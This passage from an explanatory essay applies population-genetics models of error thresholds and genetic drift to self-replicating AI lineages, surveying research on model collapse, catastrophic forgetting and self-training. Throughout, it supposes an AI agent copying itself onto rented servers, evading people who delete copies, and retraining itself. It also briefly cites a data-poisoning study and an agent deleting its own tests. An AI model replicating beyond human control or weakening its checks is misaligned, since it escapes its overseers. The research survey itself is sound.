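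Researchers at the University of Texas, including Bull, tested the theory by using two decades of work on T7, a virus that infects *E. coli*, to predict how it would decline under a mutagen. Instead, after 200 generations with the drug, the viruses replicated 90% faster than their ancestors (The New York Times, 2010). A likely reason is that a mutagen increases the supply of beneficial mutations as well as harmful ones. Both conditions leave out beneficial mutations, so a population can escape a predicted extinction by improving before it shrinks too far.

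### Survival of the flattest

Eigen's formula assumes a very simple fitness landscape, meaning the way fitness varies across all possible sequences. One sequence is fitter than all the others, and the others are equally fit. Real landscapes need not look like this, and some have no error threshold.

Haigh's model of the ratchet has no error threshold, because in an infinite population its undamaged class may be tiny but never disappears. A threshold is also absent if every change is lethal, because the best sequence then has no damaged relatives to compete with. In models of this kind, a threshold appears only if fitness has a floor above zero, so that badly damaged members still reproduce fairly well.

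Changes that have no effect also move the threshold. If half the symbols in a sequence can vary freely, only the other half count towards *L*. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann cite an estimate of the maximum genome length for a primitive RNA organism that takes into account the many harmless changes in known RNA molecules. It is much longer than earlier estimates.

A landscape can also have several thresholds. Bull and his co-authors calculated an example with 40 sites, in which fitness falls in steps as mutations accumulate. As they raised the mutation rate, the population first dropped from the perfect sequence to a broad step with 5 to 14 mutations, then to another with 15 to 31. It skipped the step with 1 to 4 mutations, which was fitter than the steps below it but too narrow to hold a population.

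Biologists call this survival of the flattest. When errors are frequent, a type that tolerates changes can displace a fitter type that doesn't, as type B displaced type A. Experiments with digital organisms and simulated RNA molecules have shown this. The drift robustness that LaBar and Adami found has a similar effect, but it comes from small populations and does not require a high error rate.

Robustness is a limited defense against copying errors. In O'Dea and colleagues' models, high mutation rates could favor more robust viruses, but this was unlikely to substantially raise the mutation rate at which extinction became certain. Heavy copying error may therefore make a population simpler and more robust without much changing the error rate at which it dies out.

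### From symbols to abilities

A checksum catches any mistake in copying an AI's weight file, so the file has no error rate per symbol. We therefore can't use its length to predict whether a lineage will decay.

Symbol errors matter for models that reproduce by writing themselves out. Judging by its share of exact copies, the program that Hintze's model wrote out picked up about one error per 5,400 characters. Those errors were all lethal, so the lineage had no error threshold. To avoid extinction, it needed an average of more than 1.4 offspring per parent. Hintze's deliberately poor copier was much closer to extinction. Each parent could make 24 offspring, but on average only about 1.3 of them were exact, which fits the near-extinction of its first few generations.

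For an agent that copies its files exactly and then modifies the copy, the quantity that corresponds to *Q* is the chance that a modified descendant keeps every ability it needs to make the next one. Call this the retention probability, *P*. If an intact system sets up *R* modified descendants, the lineage can sustain itself only if

*R* · *P* > 1

This is the extinction condition with *P* in place of e^(−*U*). *R* counts only descendants that get a machine and start running, so it depends on money, available servers and how many copies people find and delete.

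Eigen's formula applies again if the abilities fail independently. Suppose that replication takes ten abilities, such as renting a server, paying for it, moving the files and starting the model on unfamiliar hardware, and that each modification has a 3% chance of breaking each one. Then *P* is 0.97^10, or about 74%. With three descendants per system, a lineage could sustain about 36 such abilities. With a thousand, it could sustain only about 227, because the limit grows with the logarithm of *R*.

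The figures are made up, and the failures are probably not independent. Further training alters weights that many abilities share, so one bad round could break several abilities at once, while a fault in a rarely used tool might break only one. For the same average number of broken abilities per descendant, clustered failures leave more descendants intact, so the formula for independent failures would make the lineage look worse off than it is.

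Other abilities help a system replicate without being essential. Suppose systems with such an ability leave *σ* times as many working descendants as systems without it. If a lost ability does not come back, even a very large population keeps it only when *σ* times the chance of passing it on exceeds 1. An ability that doubles the number of working descendants therefore survives if more than half of them inherit it, while one that adds 5% survives only if more than 95% do.

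Survival of the flattest could apply to self-modifying agents as well. An agent with a sophisticated planner might set up three descendants, but modification leaves the planner working in only half of them. A simpler agent that follows a fixed script might set up two, 90% of which still work. The sophisticated agent would then leave 1.5 working descendants on average and the simple one 1.8, so the simple one would take over. The population would grow while its members became less capable.

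The decay argument assumes a small population, but it doesn't need to when *P* is below 1/*R*. The retention condition implies that the lineage then dies out however many systems it has, unless some of its changes raise *P* or *R*. Population size matters only when *P* is above 1/*R*, through drift and the ratchet.

*P* depends on what the system chooses to change, unlike a mutation rate per symbol. An exact copy retains everything, so a lineage that leaves half of its descendants unmodified has a *P* of at least 0.5. A lineage can also confine its changes to a part where errors are tolerable. Hintze built a small replicator that varied only one section of its program, a table of 64 letters that controlled the block-catching game. Each letter had about a 1 in 16 chance of changing, so only about 2% of offspring inherited the table unaltered. Outside the table, 16 of every 20 offspring were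 exact copies. At each step, the best of 20 offspring continued the line, based only on its game score, and the lineage reached a perfect score after 107 steps. The populations whose random changes fell on all their weights never came close to a perfect score.

The lineage was better able to find a perfect table than to keep one. Hintze reports it only up to the step at which it first scored perfectly. Each offspring had a 2% chance of being an unaltered copy, so about one step in three would produce such a copy among the 20. The score would therefore probably have fallen again, unless many of the letters made no difference to the game. The replication code also deteriorated in places where selection did not act. An error at step 2 doubled the computation needed for each copy, and one at step 97 damaged the code that varied the table, which could no longer write three of its twelve letters.

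The damaged code at step 97 suggests a version of Eigen's paradox for AI. The tests and habits that keep *P* high are themselves heritable, and a modification can break them. An agent that deletes a test because it runs slowly passes on a lower *P* to all its descendants, even though all its abilities still work at the time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a related limit, based on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. Under this hypothesis, language models above some threshold might sustain their own improvement, while those below it would need outside help or risk degrading. The paper's argument is an analogy, but the two limits are compatible. Von Neumann's is the minimum complexity needed to build a successor as good as oneself, and Eigen's is the maximum length that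 a given copying accuracy can maintain. A self-modifying lineage would have to satisfy both, with enough ability to check its own changes and few enough fragile abilities that copying errors don't destroy them.

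## What happens when models train on their own outputs?

A model that trains only on its own outputs, or on those of its earlier versions, loses rare content first and then most of its variety. Researchers call this model collapse, and it is probably the closest thing to the ratchet that anyone has measured in AI models. The agent on the rented server would risk model collapse every time it trained its model on records of its own work.

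Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They tested a simple statistical model, an image generator and a language model over several generations, training each new model on data its predecessor had generated. They concluded that indiscriminate training on generated content causes "irreversible defects".

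The review *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two stages of collapse in models trained on their own outputs. In early collapse, a model loses the rare content in its training data. In late collapse, its outputs cluster in a narrow range and no longer reflect the variety of the original data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines an extreme form, total collapse, in which the model gives all its probability to a single token (a word or piece of a word). A model in early collapse may still handle ordinary requests well, so its users could easily miss the problem.

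### How rare content disappears

Suppose that one in every thousand texts a model writes explains how to repair a corrupted database, and that its successor trains on 1,000 of those texts. On average one of them covers the repair, but there is a 37% chance that none does. In that case the successor can't learn the repair, and its own texts will leave it out too. If two texts cover it, the successor will write about it twice as often, and the next sample will probably include it. The frequency changes by chance in each generation, but once it reaches zero it stays there. If every generation trains this way, the chance that the repair has disappeared is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

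A topic that takes up a tenth of the texts is much less likely to disappear than a rare one, since a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 texts on it. Rare topics therefore tend to disappear first, and each generation samples from a slightly narrower range than the last.

### Gilestro's inheritance model

Gilestro turns this process into a model with exact formulas. A model's knowledge is a list of items, each standing for a fact, a skill or a way of behaving. Each item has a frequency *p*, the chance that a single output is that item. A generation has three steps:

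1. Draw *n* examples from the parent.
2. If real data are available, add *m* examples from a fixed source outside the lineage.
3. Set the child's frequencies to those in the combined training set.

When a lineage retrains only on its own outputs, the standard model of genetic drift describes how it changes, with the training examples as the population. The speed of drift therefore depends on how many examples each child trains on, and only indirectly on how many systems there are. A single system that retrains on a million examples drifts slowly, while a hundred systems that each retrain on fifty examples of their own all drift fast.

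As with the surnames, diversity (*H* = 1 − Σ*p*²) is the chance that two random draws differ, and without real data its expected value after *t* generations is

*H_t* = *H₀*(1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With 200 examples per generation, diversity halves in about 138 generations, and about 8% remains after 500. With 1,000 examples, the lineage still has 99% of its diversity after ten generations, but there is an 84% chance that the database repair, which started in one text per thousand, would have vanished by then. Diversity depends mostly on common items, so it is a poor guide to rare ones, much as mean fitness is a poor guide to the undamaged class in Haigh's model.

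### How much real data a lineage needs

Real data stop the decline at a level above zero, and the level has a simple explanation. Take two examples from the latest training set and trace each one back through the generations. In any one generation, the chance that both go back to the same example is about 1/*n*. The chance that one of them turns out to be real is about 2*m*/*n*. If they meet in a common ancestor first, they are the same item. If one of them turns out to be real first, they differ as often as two examples from the source. The second event is 2*m* times as likely as the first, so the lineage keeps a fraction of about

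2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

of the source's diversity. Both chances shrink in proportion to *n*, so *n* cancels out, and the number of real examples matters while their share of the training set does not. This holds when *m* is much smaller than *n*. Gilestro's full formula, *H\** · *m*(2*n* + *m* − 1)/(*n* + 2*nm* + *m*²), where *H\** is the source's diversity, also covers larger values of *m* and agrees with the simulations to within 0.5%.

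One real example per generation therefore keeps two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep 95%. Ten examples preserve just as much whether they make up 5% of a training set of about 200 or 0.0005% of a set of two million. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, that an isolated population needs about one migrant per generation. Diversity rises smoothly with the number of real examples, so there is no threshold at which a lineage becomes safe, and it never quite reaches the diversity of the source.

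Rare items need far more. An item with frequency *p* appears at least once among *m* real examples with probability 1 − e^(−*mp*). If *m* is 1/*p*, that is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The table shows how differently the two rules behave, for training sets much larger than *m*:

| Real examples per generation | Share of the source's diversity kept | Chance that a one-in-10,000 item is among them |
|---|---|---|
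| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

Ten real examples per generation would be enough if only diversity mattered, but an item that occurs once in 10,000 examples would appear among them only about once in a thousand generations. With 10,000 real examples, the item would appear about once per generation on average. Even that is a minimum, because a single copy can be lost when the next child model trains on a new sample.

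Choosing which real data to use helps. Gilestro split 1,000 items into ten topics and allocated the same number of real examples in two ways. When all of the examples went to one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived. When they were spread evenly over all ten, 7% did.

### Do trained networks behave like the model?

Neural networks don't copy the frequencies in their training data exactly. In Gilestro's tests, two networks that generated sequences assigned some probability to items absent from their training data, so they collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts but also produced items that don't exist in the real data. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than predicted.

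That image generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and draw new ones. Gilestro trained it on handwritten digits of thirty kinds (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses, some of them rare), and then trained a fresh copy on the previous one's drawings, fifteen times. A separate classifier counted the kinds that each generation could still draw, and the number fell from thirty to one. When about 10% of each generation's training data were real digits, all thirty kinds survived. Under the formula, about 5% should have been enough to keep most of the diversity, and Gilestro attributes the difference to the network's bias toward common outputs.

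In a language-model experiment mainly about merging models, real data also protected old skills. Three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned one new skill per generation for six generations, from 300 new examples plus 150 real examples of earlier skills. In the lineages that never merged, accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88. The models learned from real datasets throughout, so the experiment tests whether real data preserves skills but not whether training on model outputs causes collapse.

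The formulas are standard population genetics and don't depend on Gilestro's experiments. The results on trained networks need more caution because they come from a single-author preprint, and Gilestro reports that AI models wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under human direction. But the rule that the count matters fits independent work. Gilestro cites a study of data poisoning (planting documents in training data to create a hidden behavior) in which about 250 documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models saw over twenty times more data than the smallest.

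### Five rounds of retraining on code

The inheritance model tracks which items survive, not whether they are correct. Correctness is easy to measure in code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code models (SantaCoder, StarCoder2, Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters), each on its own output, for five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps.

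The experiment compared five policies for selecting programs. One accepted every program. Two applied fixed rules that did not depend on the model. One of these required the program to compile, and the other required it to be at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive. In the remaining two, the model reviewed 20,000 of its own programs and kept a quarter, choosing either the ones it found most predictable or the ones it rated most clearly "good" rather than "bad".

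The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in that order. For each kind of review, it shows the policy that did best on HumanEval+ after five rounds, so it somewhat overstates how well review works.

| Model | Start | No review | Best fixed rule | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
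| StarCoder2 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting point under every policy. On HumanEval+, the models kept 12% to 47% of their original score without review and 33% to 61% with the best review. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no review than with either review shown. The differences between policies are also small in absolute terms. SantaCoder's gain from self-review, for example, is about five of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. The robustness runs also used only one random seed.

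The fixed rules that Song and colleagues call a stand-in for human review are weak, because none of them checked whether a program did what the prompt asked. After ten rounds with the compile rule, 89% of 500 sampled programs passed a lenient execution test, but only 11% ran without any error. Nearly all the others that passed had failed to import a library, which the test did not count as a failure.

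Self-review did even less to select programs that pass the execution test. In the fifth round, 32% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder chose itself passed, compared with 33% of its unreviewed programs and 90% of those that passed the compile rule. It is therefore unclear why self-review came out ahead on HumanEval+ for three of the four models.

Song and colleagues also prove that self-review becomes useless if the reviewer comes to rate everything the model is likely to write equally highly. Let *p* be the chance that the model writes a given program, *r* the chance that the reviewer accepts it, and *Z* the average acceptance rate over everything the model writes. The program's share of the reviewed training data is then *p* · *r* / *Z*. If the ratings are all equal, *r* equals *Z* and the share is just *p*, so training on reviewed programs is the same as training on all of them. This can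 happen when one model does both the writing and the reviewing, because the two change together.

Genetic drift can't explain most of this decline. With 5,000 examples per round, Gilestro's formula predicts a 0.1% loss of diversity after five rounds. Rare items would disappear faster, but these tests contain mostly basic problems. Drift also builds up gradually, whereas SantaCoder, trained without review, lost 7.9 of its total 9.8 points on HumanEval+ in the first round.

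An experiment with fresh data supports the same conclusion. Song and colleagues added 250 new verified examples to each round, which by Gilestro's formula should preserve over 99% of diversity. After five rounds the model had kept only 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% under the execution filter alone and 36% with neither the filter nor the new examples. A likely cause is that the models trained on wrong programs and learned to write them. The training may also have damaged abilities that the models already had. The study can't separate these two causes because none of its five policies trained a model on human-written code for comparison.

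### Replacing or accumulating data

Most demonstrations of collapse throw away the old data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead trained each model on the original real data plus everything earlier models had generated, and the collapse no longer occurred. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that this held for several kinds of model, including language models and image generators.

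A simple example shows how errors can accumulate. Suppose a model learns only one number, the average height of a population, from *n* measurements, and its expected squared error is *V*. Its successor trains on *n* heights that the first model generated. The successor inherits the first model's error and adds its own, so its expected squared error is 2*V*. After *t* generations the expected squared error is *tV*, which grows without limit.

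Now suppose that the second model trains on the old measurements and the new ones together. The new batch is only half of its data, so the chance error in that batch moves the average half as far and adds *V*/4 to the squared error. In the third generation, the new batch is a third of the data and adds *V*/9. The total is

*V*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which approaches *V* · π²/6, or about 1.64*V*, and never exceeds it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit and supports accumulation for a wider range of statistical models.

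The real data's share of the training set shrinks to a tenth after ten generations and eventually approaches zero, but the number of real examples stays the same, so Gilestro takes the result as support for the rule about counts. With accumulation, though, the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first, and a lineage that moves between servers would have to carry all of it or store it somewhere safe. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse when the models are sufficiently well-behaved, but that some other models collapse severely despite it.

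*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its analysis, training on a mix of real and synthetic data adds an error term that persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Larger models are generally harmed more when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. According to *Context Collapse*, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

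*Position* (2025) argues that researchers use the term model collapse in conflicting ways, and it disputes the claim that even the smallest amount of synthetic data causes critical degradation. A large enough share of real data is known to be sufficient for stability, but the paper points out that it is not necessary.

The two sides mostly measure different things. In the example of heights, suppose that the synthetic measurements are 10 centimeters too high on average and make up 0.1% of the data. The model's estimate will stay about 0.1 millimeters too high however many measurements it gets. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse because more data no longer help, although the error is tiny and doesn't grow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows from one generation to the next, which is the question that matters for the decay argument. A lineage whose error levels off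 keeps its abilities, though it can't improve indefinitely by training on such data.

The recommended amount of real data varies for the same reason. Gilestro cites work on regression (fitting a formula to data) in which the best share of real data is about 60%, far above the 5% in the inheritance model or the 10% in the digit experiment. That work weighs every prediction error equally, whereas Gilestro looks at which items survive.

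### Can a check replace real data?

A verifier, such as a human or a better model, can add outside information even when all the training data are synthetic. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show this for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They also retrained an image generator on its own images of handwritten digits for forty rounds. The version with a verifier produced clearer, more realistic digits, while the version without one degraded badly.

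In the analysis by Yi and colleagues, the verifier improves the model at first, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's knowledge. A model that starts out worse than its verifier therefore gains, but a model could lose its advantage in any area where it started out better, and it will probably adopt the verifier's errors.

The amount of data in each round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) repeatedly trained models on their own answers to math problems, filtered by a reward model (a model trained to score answers). When each round used the same amount of data, performance rose and then fell. When the amount increased from round to round, performance mostly kept rising, although some models declined after very long training. A filter can therefore delay the decline without preventing it, and a lineage with a fixed computing budget would be at a disadvantage.

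According to Chen and colleagues, self-training generally works where a system can check the answers, as in code and math, and degrades where it can't. The results on code models fit this pattern because the rules in that study didn't involve running programs against tests of their behavior. The pattern also helps explain why developers can use so much synthetic data. Gilestro notes that in documented cases, synthetic data make up more than 98% of the data developers use for alignment, the stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Developers can filter and test such data, and they don't usually train each model only on the last one's outputs.

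### When would a lineage run out of real data?

A lineage that copies itself between rented servers has a network connection, so it would rarely lose all access to real data. It could download text from public collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe collections that range from hundreds of gigabytes to more than a hundred trillion tokens. The 10,000 real examples per generation that protect a one-in-10,000 item would total only about 60 megabytes at 1,000 words each.

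An AI system can also choose the data itself. Yang and colleagues cite a web crawler that chose pages using a model's estimate of how useful each would be for training. It visited 21% of the pages and achieved more than 95% of the performance of an ideal selection. An agent trying to keep its skill at repairing databases could search for database manuals, and would then need much less real data than if it sampled the web at random.

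Some of what an agent downloaded would be the output of other models. *Context Collapse* suggests identifying synthetic content and removing it, but that is difficult with new text. Older archives avoid the problem, since an intact 2019 snapshot of the web contains no text generated after that year. But they don't cover newer software, which an agent needs to keep running.

Real data are hardest to find for abilities that only the lineage uses. No public archive shows how to operate its planner, its memory format or the tools it has written, so its own logs may be the only source. These logs also include error messages, test results and server replies, which the model did not write. An agent that kept these records and trained mainly on the attempts that worked would have some real data about even its most unusual skills, but it would have no recent records of a skill it had not used for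 several generations.

The lineage would also have to use the data. Training on 10,000 extra documents takes little compute, but protecting an item that appears in one document in ten million requires about ten million random documents per generation, which may be more than a small lineage has the compute to train on. Searching for the topic takes less compute, but the agent has to know what to search for. If a generation has already lost a rare skill, nothing in its outputs would show that the skill is missing, so an agent that wanted to restore it would need an old test, an old record or an old copy of itself to compare with.

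## Why can further training destroy a model's abilities?

Further training can destroy a model's abilities because it changes weights that those abilities depend on, while measuring performance only on the new task. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Unlike model collapse, it doesn't require bad data. An agent that trained its model on a thousand flawless records of server work could still lose much of its skill at repairing databases.

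### How a new task overwrites an old one

Training changes the weights in small steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one step on a new task B:

*θ′* = *θ* − *η* · ∇*L_B*(*θ*)

Each step of training on a task B changes the model's weights by the rule *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L_B*(*θ*), where *θ* is the weights, *L_B* is the model's error on task B, ∇*L_B* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. The formula does not include the error on an older task A, so nothing in the training prevents a step that makes the model worse at A.

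A toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1. Its old task is to add them, and the right answer is 2. Its new task uses only *a*, and the right answer is also 2. Training on the new task raises *a* to 2 but leaves *b* at 1, because the error on that task does not depend on *b*. The model now answers 3 on the old task. Training on both tasks at once would have found weights of 2 and 0, which solve both, so the model forgot the old task only because it was trained on them one after the other.

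The squared error on the old task is the square of the distance *a* moved. Moving *a* by 0.1 gives an error of 0.01, too small to notice. Ten such moves in the same direction give an error of 1, a hundred times as much. A lineage that trained its model a little in every generation could therefore look safe for several generations and then lose abilities quickly.

In a model with billions of weights, training on two unrelated tasks mostly changes the weights in unrelated directions, so training on one often barely affects performance on the other. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) gives this as part of the explanation for a surprising result with robot-control models. Researchers tuned large pretrained models on one task after another by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the models forgot little. Catastrophic forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of several conditions,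 including the large pretrained model.

### What models lose over successive rounds

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on 20 invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. After the twentieth, they tested the model on the first 19 using questions it had not seen. It answered 1% of them correctly when each round of training had repeated the same statement in two formats, and 46% when each round had used 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences of the fact.

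They then separated the effect of how the model learned a fact from the effect of what it learned afterwards. They taught the model one fact and then ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage.

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

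How the model was trained on the first fact made no clear difference to whether it still knew that fact, but how it was trained on the later facts made a difference of about 38 points. In a lineage, a descendant trained carelessly could lose knowledge from its ancestor, however well the ancestor had stored it.

Forgetting also affects methods that make much smaller changes. Knowledge editing finds the weights that seem to hold a fact and alters only those. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. With two standard methods, the edits stopped working after about 2,000, and the model also became much worse at the unrelated task of telling positive movie reviews from negative ones. When the researchers made all 10,000 edits in one joint calculation, the model kept both the edits and its general ability.

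One of the two failed methods, AlphaEdit, tries to protect earlier edits, but its formula preserves the answers that the current weights give, including any small errors from earlier rounds. Each new round preserves those errors and adds its own. According to the analysis by Liu and colleagues, in the worst case the changes to the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number if it protects them as AlphaEdit does. With the joint calculation, the bound on the changes does not grow with the number of edits.

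Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can fail even sooner. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply within 50 successive edits for every method. By 250 edits, accuracy had fallen to nearly zero on both versions of Qwen3-VL for two methods that fine-tuned the last language layer. The smaller model did much better on its most recent edits than on its earliest ones with the fine-tuning methods, as one would expect from forgetting.

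The case closest to the agent on the rented server is probably SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), in which a model writes its own training examples and settings and then trains on them. Performance on earlier tasks gradually declined as these self-edits accumulated, although the model did not collapse completely over multiple updates. The experiment included nothing to prevent forgetting, so this is a baseline that better methods might improve on.

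Forgetting appears milder in commercial practice. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 released models with the versions developers had started from, using 12 public benchmarks. They counted the questions a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it. An average score can hide these losses, because a model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same score. They also subtracted the changes that guessing alone would produce. For example, if a model guessed at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training, it would seem to have forgotten 25% of them.

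Most of the models had forgotten little or a moderate amount. The largest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge, while scores in math and logic often rose. Larger models generally forgot less, although an earlier study that Harmon and colleagues cite found the opposite.

These results are some of the best evidence that a round of training doesn't always do serious harm. But each comparison covers one stage of training by a professional developer, who can test many versions and release the best. A lineage would go through many stages, and it would have to do its own testing.

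### Lost knowledge and misread tasks

Several experiments suggest that a model may still have knowledge after further training, even if it fails tests it once passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* seems to overstate the loss when it describes forgotten knowledge as destroyed and unrecoverable without retraining.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact. Learning a fact raises this probability. In 54 cases the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and later failed every question about it, yet a median of 69% of the increase remained. The weights still held a trace of each fact, but the model did not use it when answering questions. This trace does not amount to working knowledge, and nobody tested whether these facts would come back.

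Some lost abilities return with further training. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), researchers fine-tuned an image-and-text model on five tasks in sequence. Some versions got much worse at earlier tasks when they learned to count objects, then recovered when they learned to identify birds. They had not practiced the earlier tasks in between, so much of the ability had been only temporarily inaccessible.

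A likely reason is that the model responds as if it had been given a different task. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained heavily on code might answer a question about US presidents with a response followed by a program, which sometimes contained the answer. Other models gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. The test marks such answers wrong even if the model could produce the right one. Showing the coding models a few solved examples reduced the problem. Harmon and colleagues also cite studies in which fine-tuning mainly damaged the ability to follow instructions, or changed the model's inference about which task it faced.

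The distinction matters for the comparison with Muller's ratchet, which requires losses to be permanent. If much forgetting is a misreading that leaves the ability intact, a lineage could recover abilities that a strict ratchet would have removed for good. But an ability is useless while it stays out of reach. If an agent's planner starts returning plans in a format that the rest of its code can't parse, the agent fails its long jobs just as it would if the planner had forgotten how to plan.

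### A collapse under a correct reward

In all of these cases the model learned something new, but Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, studied models that got worse at the task they were practicing. Lin trained versions of Qwen-2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming problems. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a computer ran them against tests. Training then made the programs that passed more likely in future, using REINFORCE, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The reward came from the tests, so it did not depend on the model's opinion of its own work.

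In one 200-step run, the share of the 7B model's programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The problems came from the same collection throughout, and the reward did not change.

Lin calls this over-optimization within a task. In Lin's account, early training strengthens useful habits the model already had. Further training narrows the model to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards and overwrites its broad knowledge of programming. The probabilities of all possible programs must add up to one, so making some programs more likely makes the rest less likely, including good solutions the model happened not to write. Lin did not measure the variety of the programs during training, so the account is plausible but untested. It fits earlier work Lin cites, though, in which repeated self-training raised scores on the target test but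 made the outputs less varied.

The 200-step run is weaker evidence than it appears, because it used a single random seed. The score at each step also came from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem, so an easy or hard problem could change it a lot. This effect is clear in a follow-up, where Lin restarted training for 20 steps from the model saved at step 50, near the peak, and from the one saved at step 150, after the decline. The first run ended at 81% and the second at 0%, but their averages over all 20 steps were nearly the same, at 27% and 24%.

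Lin's longer experiments chained ten campaigns of 20 steps, each continuing from the model the previous one had produced. With five seeds at 7B, the average campaign peaked at 34% and ended at 17%. Part of that gap is probably noise, since the best of 20 noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one. No campaign fell by more than 50 points, so the short campaigns did not reproduce the full crash. The 3B model's score also rose and fell, ending its chains at an average of 4.9%. In a one-seed trial with Gemma-3-4B, the score rose from 0% to 32.8% and returned to 0%.

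Before training, the 7B model solved 25% of a held-out set of Python problems. After five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, it solved an average of 12.3% across three seeds. But on a second set of Python problems, the models trained for five campaigns averaged 41.5%, compared with 34.2% for an untouched 32-billion-parameter model. Lin gives no score for the untrained 7B model on that set, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

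Lin compared several ways to prevent the decline. Early stopping continued each chain from the best saved version and limited the next campaign to three steps more than the last one had needed to reach its peak. GRPO, a newer training method, rewards a program for doing better than the other programs written for the same problem. CARE, Lin's own method, decides after each campaign whether to carry on, try a shorter run or go back. These are the scores of the 7B model at the end of ten campaigns:

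| Method | Average final score | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the final score, but the intervals overlap and there were few seeds. A single seed can matter a lot. The chain in the last row did well for nine campaigns, reaching 64.8% in the seventh, then fell to 0% in the tenth.

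Within a campaign, the average drop from peak to end was about the same with GRPO (16.5 points) as with plain REINFORCE (17.6). GRPO helped because less of the gain disappeared between one campaign and the next. One possible reason is that when all 16 programs pass, their rewards are equal and GRPO does not update the model, whereas plain REINFORCE still makes those 16 programs more likely. This trains the model on a small sample of its own outputs, which reduces variety by chance.

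The models declined even with a correct reward, under conditions that Chen and colleagues found favorable to self-training. The tests checked each program but not how the update would affect the rest of the model. A verifier is therefore not enough if a lineage uses it only to choose what to train on. Early stopping did much better by using the same test results to decide which version of the model to keep. But none of the methods in the table had an average above the 25% that Lin reports for the untrained model, so by this measure the lineage would have been better off without training.

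### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the model with two weights, replay finds the weights 2 and 0, which solve both tasks. It also protected the first skill in Gilestro's language-model experiment. Replay requires storage, extra training (50% more in that experiment) and knowing which abilities are worth protecting. When the old data are gone, a model can write its own examples of earlier tasks, as in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). Those examples can only contain what the model still produces, so a lineage that relied on them would risk model collapse.

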